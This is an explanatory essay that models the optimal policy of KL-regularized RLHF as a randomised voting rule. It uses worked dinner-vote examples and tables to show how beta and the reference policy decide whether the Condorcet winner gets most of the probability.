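# Does KL-regularized RLHF choose the Condorcet winner? The optimal policy as a randomised voting rule

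## How a trained language model can be read as a randomised voting rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers start with a model that already writes fluently, show people pairs of its answers, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to give the preferred kind of answer more often. People disagree, so developers have to train one model on conflicting choices. Elections pose the same problem, which mathematicians and economists have studied for more than two centuries in the field called social choice theory.

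One of the oldest tests of a voting method comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If one option would win a head-to-head majority vote against every other option, a method that passes the test always chooses it. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, giving each answer with some probability, so we can ask how much probability goes to the answer that would win all its head-to-head votes. That depends on the votes, the model the developers started from, and how hard they trained it.

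### From comparisons to a reward

Take a single prompt, "Suggest a dish for tonight's dinner", and three possible responses: curry, soup and pie. Three people rank them.

- Ann: curry, then soup, then pie
- Ben: soup, then curry, then pie
- Cho: pie, then curry, then soup

This setting is much simpler than real training. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how elections differ from RLHF. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are practically endless, each person compares only a few, and the developers want a score that also works for responses nobody has compared. Fixing the prompt and the list of responses sets aside this problem of generalisation and leaves only the disagreement between people.

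Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who prefer response y to response z. The three rankings give this table:

| Share who prefer the row to the column | curry | soup | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| curry | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| soup | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| pie | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

The next step turns the table into a score for each response, called its reward. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share preferring y to z depends only on the gap between their rewards:

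P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 0.69 means two to one, and a gap of 1 means about 73 to 27. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible under this assumption. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons.

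No set of rewards reproduces the dinner table's preferences exactly. Curry beats soup two to one and soup beats pie two to one, so the reward gap in each pair should be 0.69. Curry would then lead pie by 1.39, which implies a four-to-one preference, but people prefer curry to pie only two to one. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0.94 for curry, 0.47 for soup and 0 for pie. They rank the responses by Borda score, which is how well each response does against the others on average. The fitted model predicts 61% for curry over soup and for soup over pie, and 72% for curry over pie. These predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them.

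### From the reward to the trained model

A policy is a probability distribution over the responses: curry so often, soup so often, pie so often. Before preference training the model already has one, the reference policy π_ref. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

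KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces. The positive coefficient β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a small β lets the policy move further from the reference to increase the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two practical reasons for the penalty: the fitted reward is accurate only for text like the text people judged, and without a penalty the model may end up repeating a single high-reward answer.

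The problem has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to find. Define

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_z π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β).

Z is simply the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For every response that the reference policy can produce, taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Put that in place of r(y) in the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

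β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the only maximum is at π = π_β. This is the Gibbs policy, named after a formula of the same form in statistical physics. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding a constant to every reward again leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number.

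*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, the votes always adjust probabilities that the reference model has already assigned.

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper. DPO substitutes the rearranged formula, in which the reward is β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, into the Bradley–Terry loss and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, confirm that DPO reaches the same optimum when the model can represent the optimal policy for the true reward, as it always can when every response has its own freely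 adjustable probability. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so DPO can miss that optimum. In their example, with three responses and a policy that has one adjustable parameter, DPO lowers the probability of the best response and produces a policy with a lower average reward than the reference policy.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods share an objective only if the optimal policy makes the preferred response in every pair the more likely one. This condition looks too strict when the probabilities can be adjusted freely. The rearranged formula is an identity and holds whichever response is more likely, so DPO's best fit is still the Gibbs policy. The condition does, however, determine when a majority's preference shows up in what the model most often answers.

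Together, the steps turn a table of preferences into a probability for each response, so they form a randomised voting rule, also called a probabilistic social choice function. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) defines one as a function that takes the voters' rankings and returns one or more lotteries over the alternatives, subject to some mild conditions. One condition is that copying the whole electorate must change nothing, which the Gibbs policy meets because it depends on shares of voters rather than head counts. An election would run the lottery once, but a language model runs it each time somebody sends the prompt, so over many users the probabilities become shares of the answers people receive.

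The Gibbs policy differs from most voting rules in two ways. The developers, rather than the voters, choose β and π_ref, so RLHF is a family of rules, one for each choice of the two. The rule also generally treats the candidates unequally. Social choice theorists call a rule neutral if swapping the candidates' names on every ballot just swaps their names in the result. The Gibbs policy is neutral only when the reference policy gives every response the same probability. Otherwise, it gives an advantage to responses that the reference policy makes more likely.

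### What Condorcet's test can mean for probabilities

Brandl and Brandt define the Condorcet winner using majority margins. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. An alternative is the Condorcet winner if its margin over every other alternative is positive. Curry is the Condorcet winner in the dinner vote. Ann and Cho prefer it to soup, Ann and Ben prefer it to pie, and both margins are 2 − 1 = 1. Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie, because curry, soup and pie are each the first choice of one person. A vote can have at most one Condorcet winner, since two would each have to beat the other, and some votes have none.

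A voting rule that selects one winner is Condorcet consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends this definition to rules that return a ranking, which must put the Condorcet winner first. The extended definition suits a fitted reward, which ranks the responses. But users see draws from the policy, not the reward, and a response with the highest reward can still come up rarely because the reference policy hardly ever produced it. The paper also remarks that for a generative model, the distribution over responses is more central than a ranking or a single winner.

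Dai and Fleisig also restate the criterion for RLHF in terms of scores. Their version requires one response's score to exceed another's by some margin whenever the voters' average reward for it does. This criterion is reasonable and can be applied to responses nobody has compared, but it is no longer Condorcet's, because it averages the strength of voters' preferences instead of counting voters. If two people prefer curry to soup by 1 point each and a third prefers soup by 5, the majority prefers curry, but soup has the higher average reward.

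For a rule that returns probabilities, "the Condorcet winner wins" can mean at least three things:

- Exact Condorcet consistency: the Condorcet winner, where there is one, gets probability 1.
- Limiting Condorcet consistency: its probability tends to 1 as β tends to 0.
- Modal Condorcet consistency: it is the most probable response at the β actually in use.

The three names are not standard terms. The exact sense is the one social choice theorists normally intend. Brandl and Brandt use it, and they note that maximal lotteries, another randomised rule, satisfies it. The limiting sense applies only to a family of rules with an adjustable parameter such as β. The modal sense is close to the "probabilistic Condorcet criterion" in *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which requires the Condorcet winner to be at least as probable as any other alternative, so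 a tie for first place satisfies it. Li, Liu and colleagues also define a graded version, which requires the Condorcet winner to be at least α times as probable as each of the others.

The modal sense is weaker than the exact one but still easy to fail, even for noisy rules that seem very favourable to a Condorcet winner. Li and colleagues study rules that add noise to each majority contest and redraw the noise until some alternative wins all its contests. In their example, 101 voters rank five alternatives. Fifty-one voters rank A first and B second, and the other fifty rank B first and A last. A is the Condorcet winner, beating every other alternative by one vote, while B beats the remaining three unanimously. Under one version of the noise, B is more than four times as probable as A. This happens because noise easily overturns a margin of one vote but almost never a margin of 101, and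 A has to win four narrow contests while B has to win only one.

There is also reason to doubt that a language model should be exactly consistent. Xiao and colleagues imagine five people, three of whom prefer one response and two the other. A model that always gave the majority's response would ignore the other two people, so they suggest giving the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%. The Gibbs policy produces this split when β is 1 and the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability. Failing exact consistency is therefore not necessarily a fault, but it means that some probability goes to responses other than the majority's favourite, and it would be useful to know how much and to which ones.

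The uplift of a response y is its probability after training divided by its probability before, π_β(y)/π_ref(y). This ratio helps separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the starting model. An uplift of 2 means that the model gives the response twice as often as it did before training.

### What β and the reference policy do to the result

The table below applies the Gibbs formula to the dinner vote, with the fitted rewards 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The middle and right-hand columns use the same votes but different reference policies. In the middle column, the reference policy gives each dish one chance in three. In the right-hand column, it suggests curry 10% of the time, soup 30% and pie 60%.

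| β | Even reference: curry / soup / pie | Pie-heavy reference: curry / soup / pie |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 33% / 33% / 33% | 10% / 30% / 60% |
| 1 | 50% / 31% / 19% | 19% / 36% / 45% |
| 0.5 | 65% / 25% / 10% | 32% / 38% / 30% |
| 0.25 | 85% / 13% / 2% | 62% / 29% / 9% |
| 0.1 | 99% / 1% / under 0.1% | 97% / 3% / under 0.1% |

Curry's probability stays below 100% for every positive β. The support of the reference policy is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. When rewards are finite and β is above 0, π_β(y) for each of these responses is a positive number times a positive exponential, divided by a finite Z, so it is above zero. If the support has two or more responses, none of them can have probability 1, and exact Condorcet consistency fails whatever the votes were. A policy with only one response in its support always gives that response, regardless of the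 votes.

Lower-reward responses may keep very little probability. Let M be the highest reward in the support. Since Z cannot exceed exp(M/β), each response keeps at least π_ref(y)·exp(−(M − r(y))/β). For lower-reward responses, this bound falls exponentially in 1/β as β shrinks, but it never reaches zero. The bound requires finite rewards, which fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't always give. If everyone preferred curry to both other dishes, the loss would keep falling as curry's reward grew, so there would be no finite best fit.

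Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) study a voting rule of this form in *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy*. It gives each alternative a probability proportional to the exponential of its Borda count, the number of times voters rank it above another alternative. This is a Gibbs policy with a uniform reference policy and the Borda count as the reward. They randomise the rule for privacy, so that nobody can infer much about one person's ballot from the outcome. Every alternative must therefore keep some chance of winning, which, as they note, rules out the strict Condorcet criterion. In RLHF, the KL penalty creates the same incompatibility.

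Now let β tend to 0. Multiply the top and bottom of the Gibbs formula by exp(−M/β):

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(−(M − r(y))/β) / Σ_z π_ref(z)·exp(−(M − r(z))/β).

The exponential equals 1 at every β for a response with reward M, and tends to 0 for any other response as β goes to 0. In the limit, all the probability goes to the highest-reward responses in the support, and if several tie, they split it in proportion to their reference probabilities. If curry and soup had tied for the top reward, the pie-heavy model would have kept its original one-to-three ratio between them at every β, ending at 25% curry and 75% soup.

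When β is exactly 0, the objective has no KL term, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats RLHF as a rule that picks the response with the highest Borda score outright. The reference policy no longer affects the objective, so ties can be broken in any way, and a response that the reference policy never produces can win. For any positive β, however small, such a response has probability zero, even if every voter puts it first.

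As β grows, r(y)/β tends to 0, every exponential tends to 1, and the policy approaches π_ref. For large β, the uplift is approximately 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy. Light training therefore slightly raises the probability of answers that score above this average and slightly lowers the probability of those that score below it.

In the pie-heavy column, soup's probability rises from 30% to 38% and then falls as β decreases, while curry's rises throughout. The two limits don't show this pattern. As 1/β increases, the logarithm of a response's probability changes at the rate r(y) minus the current average reward. A response with the highest reward is never below the average, so its probability never falls as β decreases. A response with a middling reward gains probability only until the average exceeds its reward.

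Uplifts, unlike probabilities, always follow the order of the rewards, at every β and for every reference policy. The uplift of y is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with the same Z for every response, so the ratio of the uplifts of y and z is exp((r(y) − r(z))/β). This exceeds 1 exactly when r(y) exceeds r(z). With the pie-heavy model at β = 1, the uplifts are 1.91 for curry, 1.20 for soup and 0.75 for pie, in the order of the rewards, although the probabilities run in the opposite order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state the same ordering in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, where β stands for what is 1/β here.

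Which response the model gives most often is a matter of probabilities, and there the head start counts. Yang and colleagues write the comparison between two responses as a sum:

log(π_β(y)/π_β(z)) = log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)) + (r(y) − r(z))/β.

The first term on the right comes from the reference policy, and the second comes from the votes, multiplied by 1/β. If y has a higher reward than z, the trained policy makes y more likely than z exactly when the sum of these terms is positive. When the reference policy favours z, the sum is positive only if β is below (r(y) − r(z)) / log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

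With the same three ballots, the pie-heavy model's most frequent answer is pie when β is above 0.68, soup between 0.68 and 0.43, and curry below 0.43. Curry overtakes pie once β falls below 0.52, but it overtakes soup only below 0.43 because soup started three times as probable as curry. A developer who chose β = 0.5 for unrelated reasons would have a model that most often suggests soup to a group in which two out of three people would rather have curry.

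Whether RLHF favours the Condorcet winner depends on the fitted reward, β and the reference policy. Curry had the highest reward, but nothing so far guarantees that a Condorcet winner always will. If another response in the support has a higher reward, that response gets the larger uplift at every β, and the Condorcet winner's probability approaches zero as β does. The Condorcet winner may still be the most frequent answer at some larger β, but only because the reference policy already favoured it.

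The second question arises when the answer to the first is yes. If the Condorcet winner has the highest reward in the support, with no tie, limiting consistency follows. Modal consistency also follows if β is below the threshold for every response that was more probable than the winner under the reference policy. These thresholds depend on the reward gaps and on the reference policy, which existed before anyone voted.

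## When one reward score explains every comparison

The three ballots in the dinner vote did not fit the Bradley–Terry model, but those of a larger group can. Suppose fifteen people rank the same dishes:

- 5 people: curry, then soup, then pie
- 5 people: soup, then curry, then pie
- 3 people: pie, then curry, then soup
- 2 people: curry, then pie, then soup

Ten of the fifteen prefer curry to soup, ten prefer soup to pie, and twelve prefer curry to pie. The odds are two to one, two to one and four to one, so rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 reproduce all three results exactly. This is the most favourable case for RLHF, because its main modelling assumption is true.

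### Why the Condorcet winner gets the highest reward

In the Bradley–Terry model, P(x ≻ y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), and σ(t) is above one half exactly when t is positive. So a majority prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher reward. A Condorcet winner beats every other response by majority, so a response is the Condorcet winner exactly when its reward is strictly the highest. Majority preferences also cannot form a cycle, because some reward would then have to be larger than itself.

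Training can recover these rewards from the comparisons. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual loss is smallest at the true reward. For each pair, the expected loss is the cross-entropy between the real split of opinion and the predicted split, which is smallest when the two agree. Here one set of rewards makes them agree on every pair, so the result doesn't depend on how often each pair is compared, as long as some chain of comparisons connects all the responses. The reference policy often supplies the responses people compare, which doesn't affect the result here but will once no single reward fits every pair.

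So with enough data, c has the highest reward with no ties, and limiting Condorcet consistency holds whenever π_ref(c) is above zero. The limit doesn't establish how small β has to be before c gets a large share of the answers.

### The odds between two responses

Let y be any other response, and write P for P(c ≻ y). Dividing one Gibbs probability by the other removes Z, and in the Bradley–Terry model exp(r(c) − r(y)) is simply P/(1 − P). This gives

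π_β(c)/π_β(y) = [π_ref(c)/π_ref(y)] · [P/(1 − P)]^(1/β).

The odds after training equal the reference odds times the vote odds raised to the power 1/β. The vote odds are unchanged at β = 1, squared at β = 0.5, and raised to the tenth power at β = 0.1.

Suppose c and y are the only two responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and 60% of people prefer c. The vote odds for c are 1.5, and the optimal policy's odds for c are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The policy therefore produces c 55% of the time at β = 2, 60% at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5, and 98% at β = 0.1, where its odds are about 58.

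### The case for stopping at 60%

At β = 1, the model's answers split in the same way as people's votes. Xiao and Li's paper calls a policy "preference matching" if each response's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)), which makes the ratio of any two responses' probabilities equal to the odds of the vote between them. For the fifteen diners, the matching policy chooses curry 57% of the time, soup 29% and pie 14%.

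Matching has a practical use besides fairness to the minority. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish for its menu. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and it can't learn this from a model that always picks the more popular dish. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for questions of opinion or taste, which have no single correct answer.

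A matching model satisfies fewer people than a model that always gives the majority's response. In the 60–40 group, it gives a randomly chosen user the response they prefer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, compared with 60% for the majority-only model. However, matching gives the minority its preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never. That seems worthwhile when somebody reads many answers to gauge opinion, as the restaurant chain does. Matching is harder to defend when each user just wants one good suggestion for dinner.

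With more than two responses, it is also less clear what a policy should match. Among the fifteen diners, seven put curry first, five put soup first and three put pie first. Matching these first choices would give 47%, 33% and 20%, rather than 57%, 29% and 14%. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues extend matching to groups that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model by dividing the voters into subgroups that do, finding the matching policy for each subgroup, and averaging these policies by subgroup size. They state as a theorem that the choice of subgroups does not affect the result, but the fifteen ballots are a counterexample. The whole group already fits the model, so leaving it undivided gives curry 57%, while making each person a subgroup gives curry its share of first choices, 47%.

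A policy that matches the head-to-head votes satisfies modal consistency, one version of Condorcet's test. Its probabilities follow the order of the rewards, so c is the most probable response.

### How the KL term carries over the reference policy

Matching at β = 1 depends on a uniform reference policy, which is unattainable for a language model. This is the main criticism made by Xiao and colleagues. At β = 1, if the reference policy gives c 20% and y 80%, and 60% of people prefer c, then c ends up with only 27% of the answers, even with a perfect reward and exact optimisation. Xiao and colleagues call this algorithmic bias, to distinguish it from errors in the reward. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, a broad family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, does not remove the bias, because the reference probability still multiplies the result.

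In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the reference policy gives one of two responses practically no probability and training leaves it there, so the views of people who prefer that response have practically no effect on the model's output. To see how common this might be, they sampled two responses to each prompt from the openly available language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and calculated how the reference policy divided its probability between the two responses. Most splits were close to 0–100 or 100–0, while the reward model's predicted splits for the same pairs were much more even.

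They are unsure of the cause but suspect length. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has probability one half on average, a response that is 20 tokens longer than its rival starts about a million times less probable. If the longer response won a 60–40 vote, it would still be about 700,000 times less probable at β = 1.

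These figures compare exact strings, which makes the imbalance look worse than it is for users. People can phrase "have curry tonight" in thousands of ways. If all the wordings of an answer have the same reward, the odds formula applies to their total probability. Longer answers also have more possible wordings, which partly offsets the lower probability of each one. The experiment is good evidence that reference odds between particular texts are very lopsided, but weaker evidence about the odds between answers that differ in substance.

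They propose dropping the reference policy and rewarding variety directly. They prove that the matching policy maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy when the entropy has a coefficient of exactly one, and that no other regulariser has this property, apart from adding terms that don't affect the optimum. Trained this way, OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The reference policy had kept out nonsense strings, which vastly outnumber sensible ones.

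They then applied the entropy term only to responses above a chosen reference probability and kept the KL term for the rest. They tested this version by comparing how the trained model and the reward model each split probability between two sampled responses. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the average KL divergence between the splits fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57. The splits still differed substantially, and the comparison is with the reward model rather than with real people. β = 1 is also a strong penalty. In the same experiments, the standard model ended only 0.01 from the reference policy in KL divergence, compared with 0.05 at β = 0.1.

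A small β causes a different imbalance, which the paper also calls preference collapse. With an accurate reward, an even reference policy and β = 0.1, a response that more than 70% of people prefer makes up over 99% of the policy's answers. By the odds formula, a 61.3% majority is enough to reach 99%. This is a defect for anyone who wants matching, but it passes Condorcet's test because the probability goes to the response that the majority prefers. Collapse towards whatever the reference policy happened to favour fails both tests.

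### When the Condorcet winner becomes the most frequent answer

In logarithms, the odds formula gives the same condition as in the dinner vote for c to be more probable than y:

r(c) − r(y) > β · ln(π_ref(y)/π_ref(c)).

When y starts out more probable than c, let R = π_ref(y)/π_ref(c) be the size of its head start. Then c overtakes y if P/(1 − P) > R^β, so a larger β means c needs a larger majority. The share of people who must prefer c for this to happen is as follows.

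| Head start of y in the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 55.7% | 50.6% |
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 61.3% | 51.2% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 79.9% | 53.4% |

At β = 1, a response preferred by an ordinary majority has little chance against one that started ten times as probable. At β = 0.01, a bare majority is nearly enough, even against a response that started a hundred times as probable.

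For c to be the most frequent answer overall, the condition must hold against every rival. Xiao and colleagues state in general terms, in an appendix to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, that the response with the highest reward is also the most probable one if β is sufficiently small. The inequality gives a specific bound. For the response that was 20 tokens too long and had 60% support, β must be below 0.405/13.9, or about 0.03.

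A developer could instead cancel the head start by changing the reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, raise the reward of good responses that the reference policy rarely produces, using a good response that it produces often as the benchmark. By the condition above, adding β · ln(π_ref(y)/π_ref(c)) to the reward of c exactly cancels the head start of y. They want variety, so they make all the good responses equally likely instead of favouring the majority's choice among them. Subtracting β · ln π_ref(y) from the reward of every response y would cancel the reference policy altogether and leave probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)/β). This would treat all candidates equally, but the reference policy would no longer suppress nonsense.

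### How small β must be for near-certainty

Being the most frequent answer can mean very little when there are many answers, so it is worth asking when c gets nearly all the probability. Let p = π_ref(c), and let Δ be c's reward lead over the runner-up, the response with the next highest reward. The odds against c after training are

(1 − π_β(c))/π_β(c) = (1/p) · Σ_{y≠c} π_ref(y) · exp(−(r(c) − r(y))/β).

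Every rival trails c by at least Δ, so each exponential is at most exp(−Δ/β). The rivals' reference probabilities add up to 1 − p. The odds against c are therefore at most ((1 − p)/p) · exp(−Δ/β). For c to have probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that this quantity is no more than δ/(1 − δ). Solving for β gives

β ≤ Δ / [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln((1 − δ)/δ)].

This applies when the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, the reference policy already gave c a probability of at least 1 − δ. Training never lowers the top response's probability, so this remains true for any β.

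The bound is exact when all the rivals have the same reward, which is always the case with only two responses. Otherwise it is stricter than necessary. In the example of the fifteen diners, the pie-heavy reference policy gives curry a probability of 10%, soup 30% and pie 60%. Curry's reward is 0.69 higher than soup's, and the bound guarantees curry at least 99% if β is at most 0.10. The exact threshold is 0.12, because pie trails curry by twice the 0.69 used in the bound.

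Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a result of the same form for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer instead of people voting. Their candidates are strategies for solving a problem. Once the reward lead divided by β passes some finite threshold, the best strategy gets at least 1 − ε of the probability. This holds with either a KL penalty or one based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. They argue that a model which loses its alternative strategies eventually loses accuracy too, and in their experiments accuracy fell abruptly even with either penalty. Whether this concentration is a problem depends on whether the lost responses are needed.

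Two examples show that the parts of the bound behave differently. In the first, 70% of people prefer c to its only rival, but the reference policy produces c only 1% of the time. The reward for c is higher by ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces c 2.3% of the time. This share rises to half at β = 0.85/ln 99 ≈ 0.18 and to 99% at β ≈ 0.09.

In the second example, c has 999 rivals. People prefer c to each of them by 51 to 49 and are evenly split between any two rivals, and the reference policy gives all thousand responses the same probability. The reward lead of c over each rival is ln(51/49), or about 0.04. At β = 0.1, c makes up 0.15% of the answers. Its share reaches half only when β falls to 0.04/ln 999, or about 0.006, and 99% at about 0.0035. Modal consistency holds throughout, because no rival has a higher reference probability or a higher reward. But at β = 0.1, c is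 only about one and a half times as probable as each rival, and a user would have to ask several hundred times before expecting to see it.

The second result is due more to c's narrow majority than to the number of rivals. Since the 999 rivals have equal rewards, they act together like one rival with 99.9% of the reference probability. If c had 70% support against each of them, it would reach a probability of one half at β = 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the first example. If it kept a 1% reference probability but had only 51% support, it would need β = 0.009. Cutting c's reference probability tenfold lowers the threshold by a third, while narrowing its majority from 70% to 51% lowers it by a factor of 21. This is because the bound is proportional to the reward lead but depends on the reference probability only through a logarithm.

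The form of the KL penalty makes a response's rarity fairly easy to overcome. A policy that always gives c has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference policy, which is 4.6 when p is 1%. At β = 0.01, the penalty is therefore 0.046 units of reward. A 70–30 vote gives a reward advantage far larger than that, and a 51–49 vote gives one slightly smaller. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in training more generally to this form of KL, which penalises a model for producing text that is unlikely under the reference policy, but not for dropping other text that the reference policy would have produced.

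### KL coefficients in use

KL coefficients in recent research papers are mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is the closest to the setting here, since it trains small models against reward models fitted to comparisons. It tried 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for two of its models, and its final values across four set-ups ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) used 0.03 for a model that retrieves evidence from a knowledge graph, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used 0.01 for agents in four simple simulated environments, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 for school mathematics problems. *ARMOR* describes β = 1, the value at which an even reference policy gives preference matching, as an extreme penalty.

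None of these is a developer's account of training a commercial model, and most of the rewards come from automatic checks rather than votes. Still, the values give a range to try in the formula. If the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale and training reaches the optimum, c gets the following share of the answers.

| β | 60–40 vote, two responses, even reference | 70–30 vote, two responses, c starts at 1% | 51–49 vote against each of 999 rivals, even reference |
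|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2.3% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 98% | 0.15% |
| 0.03 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.38% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5.2% |
| 0.005 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a Condorcet winner beats every rival by a clear majority, the optimal policy gives it nearly all the probability at any of the published KL coefficients, even when the reference policy gives it little. If it beats many rivals by only a narrow majority, its probability goes from almost zero at a coefficient of 0.03 to almost one at 0.001, and researchers have used both values.

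The scale of the reward matters because the Gibbs policy depends on the reward only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward gap of 1 always corresponds to a 73–27 split, so β can be interpreted in terms of votes. A gap of 1 has no such meaning when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a coefficient of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution. With rewards like these, this happens because a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e to the power 1,000.

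Even a reward fitted to votes can be on the wrong scale. Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that reward models often overfit their comparisons, and suggest that r/β may then be closer to the true reward than r is. If overfitting doubled every gap between rewards, the policy at β = 2 would match the real votes.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many of these papers use, rescales the reward during training by sampling several responses to a prompt and scoring each one against the group. In the version in *Learning When to Think* (2026), the score is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group's responses are c and half are y, the scores are about +1 and −1, whether people preferred c by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. Because the scores no longer reflect the size of the majority, the formula with P/(1 − P) no longer describes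 the training target. The variant in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) subtracts the average without dividing, which keeps the gap between the rewards. Two papers that both report β = 0.01 may therefore be applying very different penalties.

Several recipes drop the KL penalty. According to *BFS-PO* (2026), the GRPO variant DAPO does so. *Learning When to Think* sets β to zero because the penalty would keep the model close to its earlier behavior, when the aim is to teach it things it rarely did before, such as answering quickly. In theory, the optimal policy without a penalty always picks the response with the highest reward, so when the Bradley–Terry model holds, it would choose the Condorcet winner even in a 51–49 vote.

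In practice the reference policy still matters, because training starts from it and can reinforce only the responses the model samples. *Clearing the FoG* samples four attempts per question. If c starts with a probability of 1%, 96% of groups that size will not include it, so most early training on that prompt cannot directly reinforce c.

Experiments that remove the penalty also suggest that many runs end well short of the optimum. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a small model using three methods, with and without the penalty, and average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point for each method. The paper concludes that the model stays close to where it started in either case. If so, we can infer little about the final probabilities from a low or zero coefficient, because they depend more on the length of training and the size of each step.

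Other experiments found larger effects. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text did better on a reasoning test without the penalty, but worse on general benchmarks, and its training was less stable. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that without a penalty its GRPO baseline got worse over training when rewards were sparse. The penalty in that baseline, with a coefficient of 0.04, pulled the model towards the policy that had produced the latest batch of samples, not towards a fixed reference. A moving reference changes the voting rule. If each round reached its optimum, the next would reweight the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the odds would be those of a single round with β/k. The penalty would therefore slow the shift towards the highest reward but never stop it.

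*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network is too limited to represent the Gibbs policy, a small β drives it towards a few high-reward outputs instead of the full range that the formula would keep. If those outputs are all wordings of c, the majority's answer loses only variety of phrasing.

Lowering β also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. Halpern and colleagues warn that under strong optimisation a small reward gap can move a lot of probability, so errors that look minor when developers fit the reward can become large ones in the policy. When votes are nearly even, the estimated reward of a response that appears in 2,500 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as c's lead in the vote with 999 rivals. With that many rivals, some would almost certainly come out ahead of c by chance. At β = 0.005, a rival whose estimated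 reward was 0.04 above c's would be about 3,000 times as probable as c.

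## Five voters and three colours: when the Condorcet winner gets a lower reward

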